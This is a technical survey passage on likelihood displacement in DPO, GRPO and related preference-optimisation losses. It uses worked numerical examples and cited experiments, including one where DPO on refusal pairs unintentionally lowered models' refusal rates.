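The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose training lowers the log-likelihood of the chosen response by 50 nats and that of the rejected one by 80. The difference shifts by 30 nats in favour of the chosen response, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, although the chosen response is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less likely than before.

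DPO can lower the likelihood of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely. This is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO also sharply lowered the likelihoods of both responses on test data, so the effect isn't limited to the training examples.

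Some of the fall can be justified. In the three-response example from the background section, B beats A in most comparisons but loses a little probability at the optimum because C is even better. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same rewards would lower B's log-likelihood by 8.4 nats. But a pair containing only A and B carries no information about C, so the DPO loss for that pair can't be used to tell whether a fall is justified or harmful.

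### Responses with similar representations

The last layer of a language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden embedding, which represents the text so far, and that token's unembedding vector. Because all tokens share the same hidden embedding, changing it moves the logits of many tokens at once.

A made-up example with one-number embeddings shows how this can lower the probability of a chosen token. Suppose the unembeddings of "Yes", "No" and "Never" are −1, 1 and 2, and training prefers "No" to "Never". A naive step of size 1 adds the chosen token's unembedding to the hidden embedding and subtracts the rejected one's, which changes the hidden embedding by 1 − 2 = −1. The logit of "Yes" then rises by 1, while those of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2. If the three tokens started at probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they end at about 0.29, 0.68 and 0.03.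 "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but its own probability has fallen, and all the probability that the two tokens lost has gone to "Yes", the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one token as the answer. After one round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

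| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with other meanings that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

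When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred token went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Earlier work attributed the fall to long responses, large datasets or the fine-tuning stage. None of these is necessary for it, since this experiment used one prompt and one-token responses, and models without the fine-tuning stage behaved similarly.

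For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. If $H_w$ is (3, 4) and $H_l$ is (3, 0), the score is 9 − 25 = −16. If $H_l$ is (6, 8), which points the same way as $H_w$ but is twice as long, the score is 50 − 25 = 25. The theory predicts that higher scores lead to larger falls in the chosen response's log-likelihood. It treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, and the score also replaces a set of coefficients in the exact formula with 1.

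Despite these simplifications, the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two responses in a pair, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, didn't predict the falls.

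In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the first part of the score. Because the score measures length as well as meaning, Razin and colleagues filter data with a length-normalised version.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives more direct evidence that updates spread between similar responses. A single training step on a pair raised the likelihood of the chosen response and of others with similar meanings, but barely changed the likelihood of an independently written one. The paper suggests this as a possible cause of displacement, since lowering the likelihood of a rejected response could also lower that of similar responses.

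### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same interaction in terms of gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so, up to a common positive factor,

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2.$$

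The chosen response becomes more likely only if the inner product of the two gradients is smaller than the squared length of the chosen response's gradient, and the rejected response becomes less likely only if the inner product is smaller than the squared length of the rejected response's gradient. The examples below show the possible outcomes.

| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
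|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 9 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | +4 | +1 |

The gap widens in every row, so the loss decreases. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response's gradient was longer than the chosen response's, as in the second row, which would explain why both likelihoods usually fall. The expression for the chosen response is the CHES score with its sign reversed and gradients in place of summed hidden embeddings, so the two papers describe much the same cause.

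For one-token responses, Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO raises the chosen token's likelihood, but their proof keeps the hidden embedding fixed and trains only the unembeddings. Under that assumption, a training step raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves all others unchanged. The proof doesn't contradict the "No" and "Never" example, where the damage came entirely from moving the hidden embedding. Full training changes both the hidden embedding and the unembeddings, so whether the chosen token's likelihood rises depends on the model and the data.

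Yuan and colleagues also identify where in a response the likelihood falls. They consider two responses that differ by one token in the middle. Before that token, the push to raise the chosen response's likelihood and the push to lower the rejected response's likelihood cancel. The chosen response's likelihood rises at the differing token and falls on the tokens after it, which are the same in both responses but which the model predicts from slightly different text.

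Suppose the model gives a later shared token a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.6 in the rejected one. The chosen response pushes the token's logit up by one minus its probability, or 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.4. If the two contexts are so similar that both pushes apply fully in each, the net push is −0.3. When the responses share a long ending, this happens at many positions, and the combined decrease can outweigh the gain at the one token where they differ.

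One experiment tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using tweets labelled as positive or negative. When the answer was just "Positive" or "Negative", DPO raised the chosen answer's log-likelihood. When both the chosen and rejected answers also included the word "sentiment", as in "Positive sentiment", the chosen answer's log-likelihood fell. It fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

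In the arithmetic example from Mao and colleagues, the error is in the last token, so the chosen answer should gain likelihood there. A real solution usually continues past the point where the wrong one makes its error, and the more its later steps resemble those of the wrong solution, the more likelihood it may lose.

### The squeezing effect

Responses unrelated to either member of a pair also lose likelihood, which similarity doesn't explain. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes this loss to softmax. As with BNF, lowering one token's probability shifts probability mainly to the most likely alternative, and the remaining tokens can lose probability even though no example includes them.

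If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, one naive gradient step of size 1 against the fourth token lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises every other token's logit by that token's probability.

| Token | Probability at the start | Change in logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
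| 4 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rise in the first logit increases the softmax denominator so much that any token whose logit rises by less than 0.56 loses probability. The rejected token's probability was only 0.01 and fell by 0.008, while the two middle tokens lost a total of 0.095. If the second token was the start of a good answer, the step harmed that answer more than it suppressed the bad one.

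The same step against the first token instead lowers that token's probability to 0.595 and raises the other three to 0.280, 0.113 and 0.012. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is common when another model or a person wrote the training data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why DPO often works better on responses sampled from the model being trained, since a model usually assigns its own samples a fairly high probability.

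A paired comparison can prevent squeezing at the point where its two responses first diverge. If the second token is chosen and the fourth is rejected, their logits move by +1 and −1, and the effects on the other tokens' logits cancel. The second token's probability then rises from 0.20 to 0.41, and the first token's falls to 0.52. After that point, the two responses no longer share a context, so the cancellation is incomplete.

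To see where the probability goes, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs and tracked many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and rewordings of both all became less likely, while the most likely token at each position became more likely. Summed over a response, the log-likelihood of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-likelihood of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90.

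The model predicts each top token from the preceding part of the recorded chosen response, not from earlier top tokens, so together they don't form a text it would generate. The rise in their probabilities shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

They also tested the theory by making the rejected responses more likely before DPO began. They fine-tuned one model on both responses from each pair and another on only the chosen responses, then gave both the same DPO training. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred the first model's answers over the second's 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, this rose to 69%, and Claude 3 preferred the first model's answers 60% of the time. The other responses also lost likelihood more slowly, as the theory predicts. This method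 needs no new loss function, but it temporarily teaches the model to produce bad answers, which would be risky if those answers were dangerous.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the fall to the curvature of the loss. In its analysis, lowering a response's likelihood makes the model's prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The paper proposes using sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flatter regions of the loss, to slow that growth.

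### Losses without pairs

A loss for single responses does not compare two responses within each example, but it can still allow the likelihoods of good and bad responses to fall together if its baseline moves with them. The table uses the opening example, in which the log-likelihood of the good response falls by 50 nats and that of the bad one by 80. It gives the DPO loss for the pair and the average loss per response for KTO and BCO, all at $\beta = 0.1$.

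| Loss | At the start | After both responses fall |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| BCO, baseline at the midpoint of the two rewards | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| KTO, baseline of zero | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| BCO, baseline fixed at zero | 0.69 | 2.50 |

BCO's midpoint falls when both groups of responses fall, so the loss decreases much as it does under DPO. The batch average in ELBO-KTO has the same weakness. If the baseline is fixed at zero, BCO's loss rises steeply when both groups fall. KTO's loss barely changes, so the fall brings no benefit, but a good response 50 nats below the baseline gets less than 3% of the maximum gradient and is unlikely to recover. DRO and QRPO avoid the problem in principle because they set a target for each response.

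Entanglement can also occur without pairs. A step that lowers the likelihood of a bad response also lowers that of a good one if their gradients have a positive inner product, even if they answer different prompts. Most experiments with single labels split existing pairs, so each good response still has a similar response among the bad ones. A log with one answer per prompt has fewer such matches, but it may still contain refusals labeled good for dangerous requests and bad for harmless ones, and those refusals could share most of their wording.

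Squeezing may be even worse without paired responses. When a response is labeled bad, no paired preferred response raises the probability of a better token at the point where the two would diverge, so the step in the four-token example applies in full. Limiting the downward push, as BNF and TOPR do, slows the squeezing but doesn't change its direction.

Little direct evidence shows which of these effects dominates. Yuan and colleagues draw no general conclusion about KTO because the outcome depends on the weights for good and bad labels. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, a Pythia-6.9B model's average answer length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 during KTO training, and the model's win rate fell by 6.64%. Longer answers are only an indirect sign of drift, but the result suggests that removing the contrast between responses isn't enough to keep a model near its starting behaviour.

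### Displacement in GRPO

GRPO has no fixed pairs either. Its wrong answers are recent samples from the model being trained, so they shouldn't be very unlikely, and squeezing should be mild.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, nevertheless found likelihood displacement. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they started from the same model, made one GRPO update and measured how the log-likelihood of the correct answers changed. It fell for some correct answers and barely rose for many others. When they left the wrong answers out of the update, the gains were several times larger on many questions.

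The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, the model listed the prime numbers below 30 correctly but left 29 out of a later list, so it counted eight odd primes instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token of that answer equally, including the correct steps. This supports the idea that similarity causes displacement separately from squeezing, because displacement persists even when answers are sampled from the current model.

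When wrong answers were discarded from GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for standard GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead kept the wrong answers but removed or reduced the penalty on tokens whose hidden embeddings were too similar to those in correct answers. This consistently made the likelihood of correct answers rise more, and it raised average accuracy to 41.9%.

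The accuracy scores support the remedy less strongly than the likelihood measurements support the mechanism, because these differences in accuracy are small. One of the five tests, AIME24, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to that test and about 0.7 to the average. That accounts for most of the improvement from 41.1% to 41.9%, and for half of the drop when training ignored wrong answers. The gain was larger on Qwen2.5-3B, from 33.9% to 36.3%, mainly because of five more correct answers on a test of 40 questions.

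*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call a search tool while answering. Its theory combines both explanations, implying that wrong answers do more damage when they resemble correct ones and when the model assigns them low probability. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that sampling adds another distortion. If a question has one correct answer and 999 wrong ones, a calculation over every answer would spread the downward push across all 999. If GRPO samples eight answers, including the correct one, it concentrates the push on the other seven, and the model may learn to avoid those seven without moving away from wrong answers in general.

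### When displacement does harm

A fall in a preferred response's likelihood is weaker evidence about quality than it seems. If a 200-token response loses 50 nats of log-likelihood, each token becomes about 22% less likely on average, but the model would almost never have written that exact text anyway. The model's quality depends on the answers it now writes, and the likelihood of the recorded response doesn't show whether those are better or worse.

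*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared the likelihoods of better and worse responses with win rates against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither raising the likelihood of better responses nor widening the gap between better and worse ones consistently improved performance. The models that best combined a high likelihood for better responses with a low likelihood for worse ones did not perform best. Forcing up the likelihood of better responses may therefore not fix what limits performance, at least for chat.

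Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. Some evidence suggests that pushing bad responses down is useful beyond the training data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes. Late in training, the downward push helped shape the model's behaviour on data unlike the training set, which may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

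The strongest evidence of harm comes from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. They ranked refusals above answers that complied and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals.

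DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Training had lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and probability moved to answers that complied. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

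Displacement may do less harm in chat because ordinary questions have many acceptable answers, so the displaced probability will often go to a reasonable one, whereas the main alternative to refusing a request is complying with it. Displacement should be most dangerous where the chosen and rejected responses are similar and the likely alternatives are much worse than both.

### Changing the data or the loss

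One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores after normalising for length. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Computing the scores takes only one pass through the data, but the method discards at least 85% of the comparisons, which is expensive if human annotators made them.

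Another option is to add a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response, as SLiC-HF and CPO do. In the second row of the gradient table, the chosen response changed by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. If the added term makes the upward push 1.5 times as strong, the changes become 6 − 5 = +1 and 7.5 − 9 = −1.5. If it makes the push twice as strong, the changes become +3 and +1, so the rejected response rises too. The right strength depends on the pair. It also changes during training, because DPO's weight shrinks as the gap widens but the added term's weight does not.

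In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that such a term can control the likelihood of better responses, but pushing that likelihood too high can still lower performance.

*DPO-Shift* instead reduces the weight on the rejected response's reward. With a weight of 0.75 in the same example, the chosen response changes by 4 − 3.75 = +0.25 and the rejected one by 5 − 6.75 = −1.75. The chosen response now becomes slightly more likely, but the gap between the two grows by 2 instead of 3, so the model learns the preference more slowly.

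DPO-Positive, a loss by Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference likelihood. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(h_w - h_l) - \lambda \max(0, -h_w)\big).$$

With $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1, the loss in the opening example is $-\log\sigma(3 - 5) = 2.13$, well above the 0.69 at the start. The penalty gives only partial protection because it is inside the sigmoid. At these settings, two nats of decline in the rejected response offset each nat that the chosen response loses. If the rejected response had lost 130 nats instead of 80, the loss would be 0.05 again. The penalty also applies to every fall below the reference, including justified ones like response B's.

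Yuan and colleagues propose scaling the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses to the same length. The inner product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so a small enough step won't lower the chosen response's likelihood or raise the rejected one's. This guarantee covers only the pair being trained, and a developer has to measure both gradients to use the method.

### Proximalized Preference Optimization

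Guo and colleagues fix the gap in the DPO loss by splitting it into two parts. With $u = \beta(h_w - h_l)$, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(u) = -\frac{u}{2} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12 \,\|\, \sigma(u)\big) + \log 2,$$

where the KL term compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability $\sigma(u)$. The first part pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down at constant strength. The second part is DPO's brake. It is smallest when the two implicit rewards are equal, and it doesn't depend on which response won.

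The regularization term doesn't need labels, so it can apply to any two responses. DPO applies it only between the two responses in the pair, so the probabilities of both can fall together without penalty. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) also applies it between each labelled response and everything else the model might write. Those other responses are too numerous to list, so PRO treats them as one "hyper response" whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

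A typical labelled response has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 under both the trained model and the reference model, and its implicit reward is almost exactly zero. In practice, PRO limits how far the likelihood of each labelled response moves from its value under the reference model, and this adds almost no computation.

The pairwise version is equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons in which every labelled response ties with the hyper response. If the brake gives labelled responses and the hyper response equal total weight, and $\beta$ is 0.1, a chosen response that always wins settles about 5.3 nats above its reference likelihood, and the rejected one about 5.3 nats below.

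The first part of the loss acts on one response at a time, so it also works with unpaired labels and scores. Each response is assigned its score minus the average score in the data, and the regularization term stays the same. Guo and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, splitting its preference pairs into individually labeled responses. The table gives each method's best result over several values of $\beta$. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

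| Method | Feedback | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| DPO | Pairs | 18.4% | 19.2% |
| KTO | Single labels | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| PRO | Pairs | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| PRO | Single labels | 20.5% | 30.1% |

PRO did about as well with single labels as with pairs. This suggests that a suitable constraint can replace the one the second response provides, although the usual caution about split pairs applies. On four further tests, PRO mostly matched the best competing method without clearly beating it.

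The main drawback is an extra setting, $\alpha$, for the strength of the brake. Guo and colleagues prove that the loss has an optimum when $\alpha$ is large enough, but for single labels the right value depends on the data. They removed 99% of the good responses from Anthropic-HH and trained Pythia-6.9B on the rest. With $\alpha$ at 2.5, the model produced repetitive, meaningless text and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Its win rate rose to 57.2% with $\alpha$ at 17.5, above the 53.4% it had reached with the full data, then fell to 52.0% with $\alpha$ at 25. When they removed 99% of the bad responses instead, the win rate stayed between 48% and 51% at every setting. The brake matters most when nearly all the feedback is negative, as PMPO's experiments also showed.

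PRO also can't distinguish between responses inside the hyper response. Guo and colleagues argue that this matters little, because each unlabelled response starts with a very low probability and their total is fixed. But that total is almost exactly 1 anyway, so fixing it rules out very little. In the refusal experiment, nearly all the probability belonged to responses outside the dataset, including both refusals and compliant answers. A loss that maintains the probability of the recorded refusals doesn't directly stop probability from moving between those two groups.

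## Measured log-likelihood and logit shifts in DPO, IPO, SimPO and BNF

Mao and colleagues measured how much DPO, IPO, SimPO and BNF shift a model's log-likelihoods and logits on its own answers rather than on recorded responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct models trained with these methods each answered 1,000 WildBench questions by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The researchers then compared the log-likelihoods and logits that each model gave its own answers with those that the reference model gave the same text. BNF changed log-likelihoods the least and SimPO the most, but BNF changed logits more than DPO and IPO did.

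### How Mao and colleagues defined the shifts

The log-likelihood shift of an answer is its log-ratio, and the logit shift is a sum of absolute changes:

$$\Delta\log P = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad \Delta\text{logit} = \sum_i \big|z_i^{\theta} - z_i^{\text{ref}}\big|.$$

The paper doesn't define $i$, but it probably runs over the tokens of the answer, with one logit per position. The plotted values are around 2 to 6 per token. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a sum over the whole vocabulary would be far larger unless most logits hardly moved.

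Longer answers have larger total shifts, so Mao and colleagues also divided both shifts by the number of tokens. BNF's WildBench answers were on average 11% shorter than IPO's, but BNF still had the smallest log-likelihood shift per token.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, shows how evenly the logit shift is spread over an answer. If $d_i$ is the absolute logit shift of token $i$, $\bar d$ the average and $n$ the number of tokens, the standard formula is

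$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |d_i - d_j|}{2n^2\,\bar d}.$$

For an answer of four tokens with shifts of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the total is 12, the average is 3 and $G$ is 0.33. $G$ would be 0 if all four shifts were equal, and 0.75 if only one of the four tokens shifted.

### What changed under each method

BNF had the lowest Gini coefficients, so its logit shifts were the most even. For many answers, BNF shifted the logits a lot but the log-likelihood only a little, whereas the two shifts usually grew together under the other methods. Mao and colleagues present these results as density plots without averages or error bars, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

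The token-level comparison used ten groups of equal size, formed by sorting all the tokens in DPO's answers by their log-likelihood shift. The other methods' tokens were then sorted into groups with the same boundaries. A method with the same distribution of shifts as DPO would have 10% of its tokens in each group. IPO came close to this, SimPO had more tokens in the extreme groups, and BNF had more in the middle.

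BNF's pattern fits its design, which weakens the push on a rejected token as the token falls below its reference probability. The plot doesn't show how many nats separate the methods, because the groups were sized to hold equal numbers of DPO's tokens and so vary in width. If most of those tokens barely moved, the middle groups cover a very narrow range.

The training settings could also explain part of the ranking. Mao and colleagues tested one model per method, and the learning rates came from separate searches, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

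### Large logit shifts with small changes in probability

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so the two shifts differ by the change in that denominator:

$$\Delta\log\pi(t) = \Delta z_t - \Delta\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

A logit can therefore rise a lot with little effect on the probability if the denominator rises almost as much. This happens when all the logits rise together, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the made-up example below, the vocabulary has three tokens and the answer contains the first one. The centred shift is the change in that token's logit minus the change in the average logit of the vocabulary. The KL divergence is from the trained model to the reference.

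| Model | Logits | Raw logit shift | Centred shift | Probability of first token | Log-likelihood shift | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4, 2, 0 | – | – | 0.867 | – | – |
| Trained model A | 6.5, 4, 2 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.915 | 0.054 | 0.011 |
| Trained model B | 5, 2, 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.947 | 0.088 | 0.034 |

Model A has the larger raw shift, but most of it is an offset of 2 that all three logits share. Model B has shifted more by every other measure.

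The denominator also rises with the logit when a token is already almost certain. If a token has a probability of 0.99 and its logit rises by 3 while the other logits stay fixed, its log-likelihood rises by less than 0.01 nats. Centring wouldn't remove this effect, because the token's logit has risen relative to the others. KL divergence accounts for both effects, since it depends only on probabilities.

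A third possible explanation is that the two shifts are defined differently. The log-likelihood shift sums signed values, so increases on some tokens can cancel decreases on others, which can't happen in the logit shift because it sums absolute values. This explanation is less likely for BNF, whose token-level log-likelihood shifts are mostly moderate.

Mao and colleagues tentatively favour the explanation that BNF raises all the logits at each position by the same amount. Their derivation gives no direct reason to expect this, because the gradients of BNF's loss with respect to the logits at each position sum to zero. The same is true of DPO, IPO and SimPO, because a loss that depends only on probabilities doesn't change when all the logits at a position rise equally.

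An offset can still arise indirectly, through the hidden embedding that all the logits share. In the earlier example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", the change in that embedding lowered the average logit by 0.67, even though the pushes on the logits cancelled out. It is unknown whether BNF produces larger offsets of this kind, but recording the average logit at each position would settle the question.

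### Evenness and overfitting

A common offset would also lower the Gini coefficient. Adding 3 to each shift in the four-token example gives 4, 5, 6 and 9. The differences between tokens stay the same, but the average doubles, so $G$ falls from 0.33 to 0.17. A common offset could therefore explain both the large size and the even spread of BNF's logit shifts, in which case neither would necessarily affect the model's answers.

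Mao and colleagues claim in their preprint that BNF's balanced updates effectively prevent overfitting and reduce the alignment tax. In the conference version, they suggest only that the updates may do so. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the Gini coefficient doesn't measure the size of a change. A model that moves every token by 5 has a coefficient of 0, while a model that moves one token in four by 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.75.

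### The effect of measuring models on their own answers

Each model wrote its own answers, so the four sets of shifts were measured on different texts. Greedy decoding also tends to make the log-likelihood shift positive. Suppose the reference model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and training reverses them. The trained model now writes B, whose log-likelihood has risen by 0.41 nats, while the log-likelihood of A, the reference model's greedy answer, has fallen by the same amount. Positive shifts in this experiment are therefore compatible with the falls that *DPO-Shift* reports on recorded test pairs.

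Added confidence can produce the same shift without changing the answer. If training raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.9, the model still writes A, and the log-likelihood again rises by 0.41 nats. SimPO's large shift could mean that the model writes different answers from the reference model, or that it is more confident in the same answers. Averaging over sampled tokens would distinguish the two cases, because the KL divergence is 0.08 nats for the reversal and 0.23 nats for the added confidence. Scoring all four models on one shared set of answers would make the comparison fairer.

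### Shifts by position in safety training

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took 330 dangerous requests and collected harmful answers to them from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused such requests. They then computed the KL divergence between a safety-trained model and its base model at each token position in these answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on.

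On harmful answers, the safety-trained models' next-token predictions differed from those of their base models mainly at the start and were similar after that. An experiment on the models' own greedy answers would not have shown this, because they would almost never write harmful answers themselves.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for uneven shifts across token positions that applies to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A base model that has already written the start of a refusal tends to continue it, so the later tokens need little training. Supervised fine-tuning barely changes the probabilities of tokens that are already likely, so the shifts can be very uneven even when the loss treats every position alike.

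*SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, with rewards that a program can check. The trained models' KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but was very low on general prompts. An average over a mixed set of prompts, such as WildBench, would hide this difference.

The effect of a token is hard to separate from the effect of its position in these measurements, because words such as "I" and "cannot" often come first in a refusal. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two when comparing a small model with a copy of itself that has extra safety instructions. For each token, it averages the KL divergences in both directions between the two models, then subtracts the typical value for the positions where that token occurs. If a token has an average divergence of 0.9 and its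 positions average 0.6, 0.3 is attributed to the token itself. The same subtraction could show whether SimPO's extreme shifts come from particular words or from particular parts of an answer.

### Sparse shifts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can greatly improve accuracy while changing very few token distributions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with rewards for correct answers. One used SimpleRL, which relies on GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a related method with a looser limit on increases in token probability and no KL penalty. The team ran both the base model and the trained model on answers written by the trained model, as Mao and colleagues did in their experiment.

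The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. It is zero when the models agree and can't exceed 0.69 nats, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the results. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

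The team swapped tokens between the models during generation to test whether the remaining positions mattered. Whenever the divergence passed a threshold, the other model chose the next token, up to a fixed number of swaps. The table lists the number of swaps needed to gain or lose roughly the full benefit of training.

| Training method | Tokens swapped | Share of answer | Tokens per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
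|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base model's answers | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained model's answers | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base model's answers | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained model's answers | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

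Most of the base model's substitutes were sensible words in context, but they made the rest of the solution go wrong. A small average shift can therefore hide changes that decide whether an answer is right. The results also weaken the case for even shifts, since reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy by changing a few positions.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using DAPO with a stricter upper limit on probability ratios left more positions almost unchanged than training with a looser one, but the largest shifts were larger. The strictness of the limit can therefore affect which tokens shift as well as how far the model moves overall.

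Token ranks are another measure that a common offset doesn't affect, because adding the same number to every logit preserves their order. *The Imitation Game* (2026) counts a token as shifted if the trained model chose it but the base model ranked it below third. By this measure, GRPO changed the model much less than supervised fine-tuning, whose shifted tokens often concerned formatting and presentation. But ranks don't always show changes in confidence, since a token whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.99 may have already ranked first before training.

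These studies concern reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where the model trains on its own recent samples. They don't show that DPO, IPO, SimPO or BNF would produce equally sparse shifts.

### Whether small shifts preserve reasoning

Mao and colleagues suggest that BNF's small log-likelihood shift may help preserve reasoning, and that SimPO's large one may explain its weaker results. Four methods are too few to establish this. Even if shifts and reasoning were unrelated, the method with the largest shift would have a one-in-four chance of having the worst reasoning. IPO also had a larger shift than BNF but did better on two of the four reasoning tests. KTO would have been a useful fifth case because it preserved its reasoning scores well on Llama, but Mao and colleagues didn't measure its shifts.

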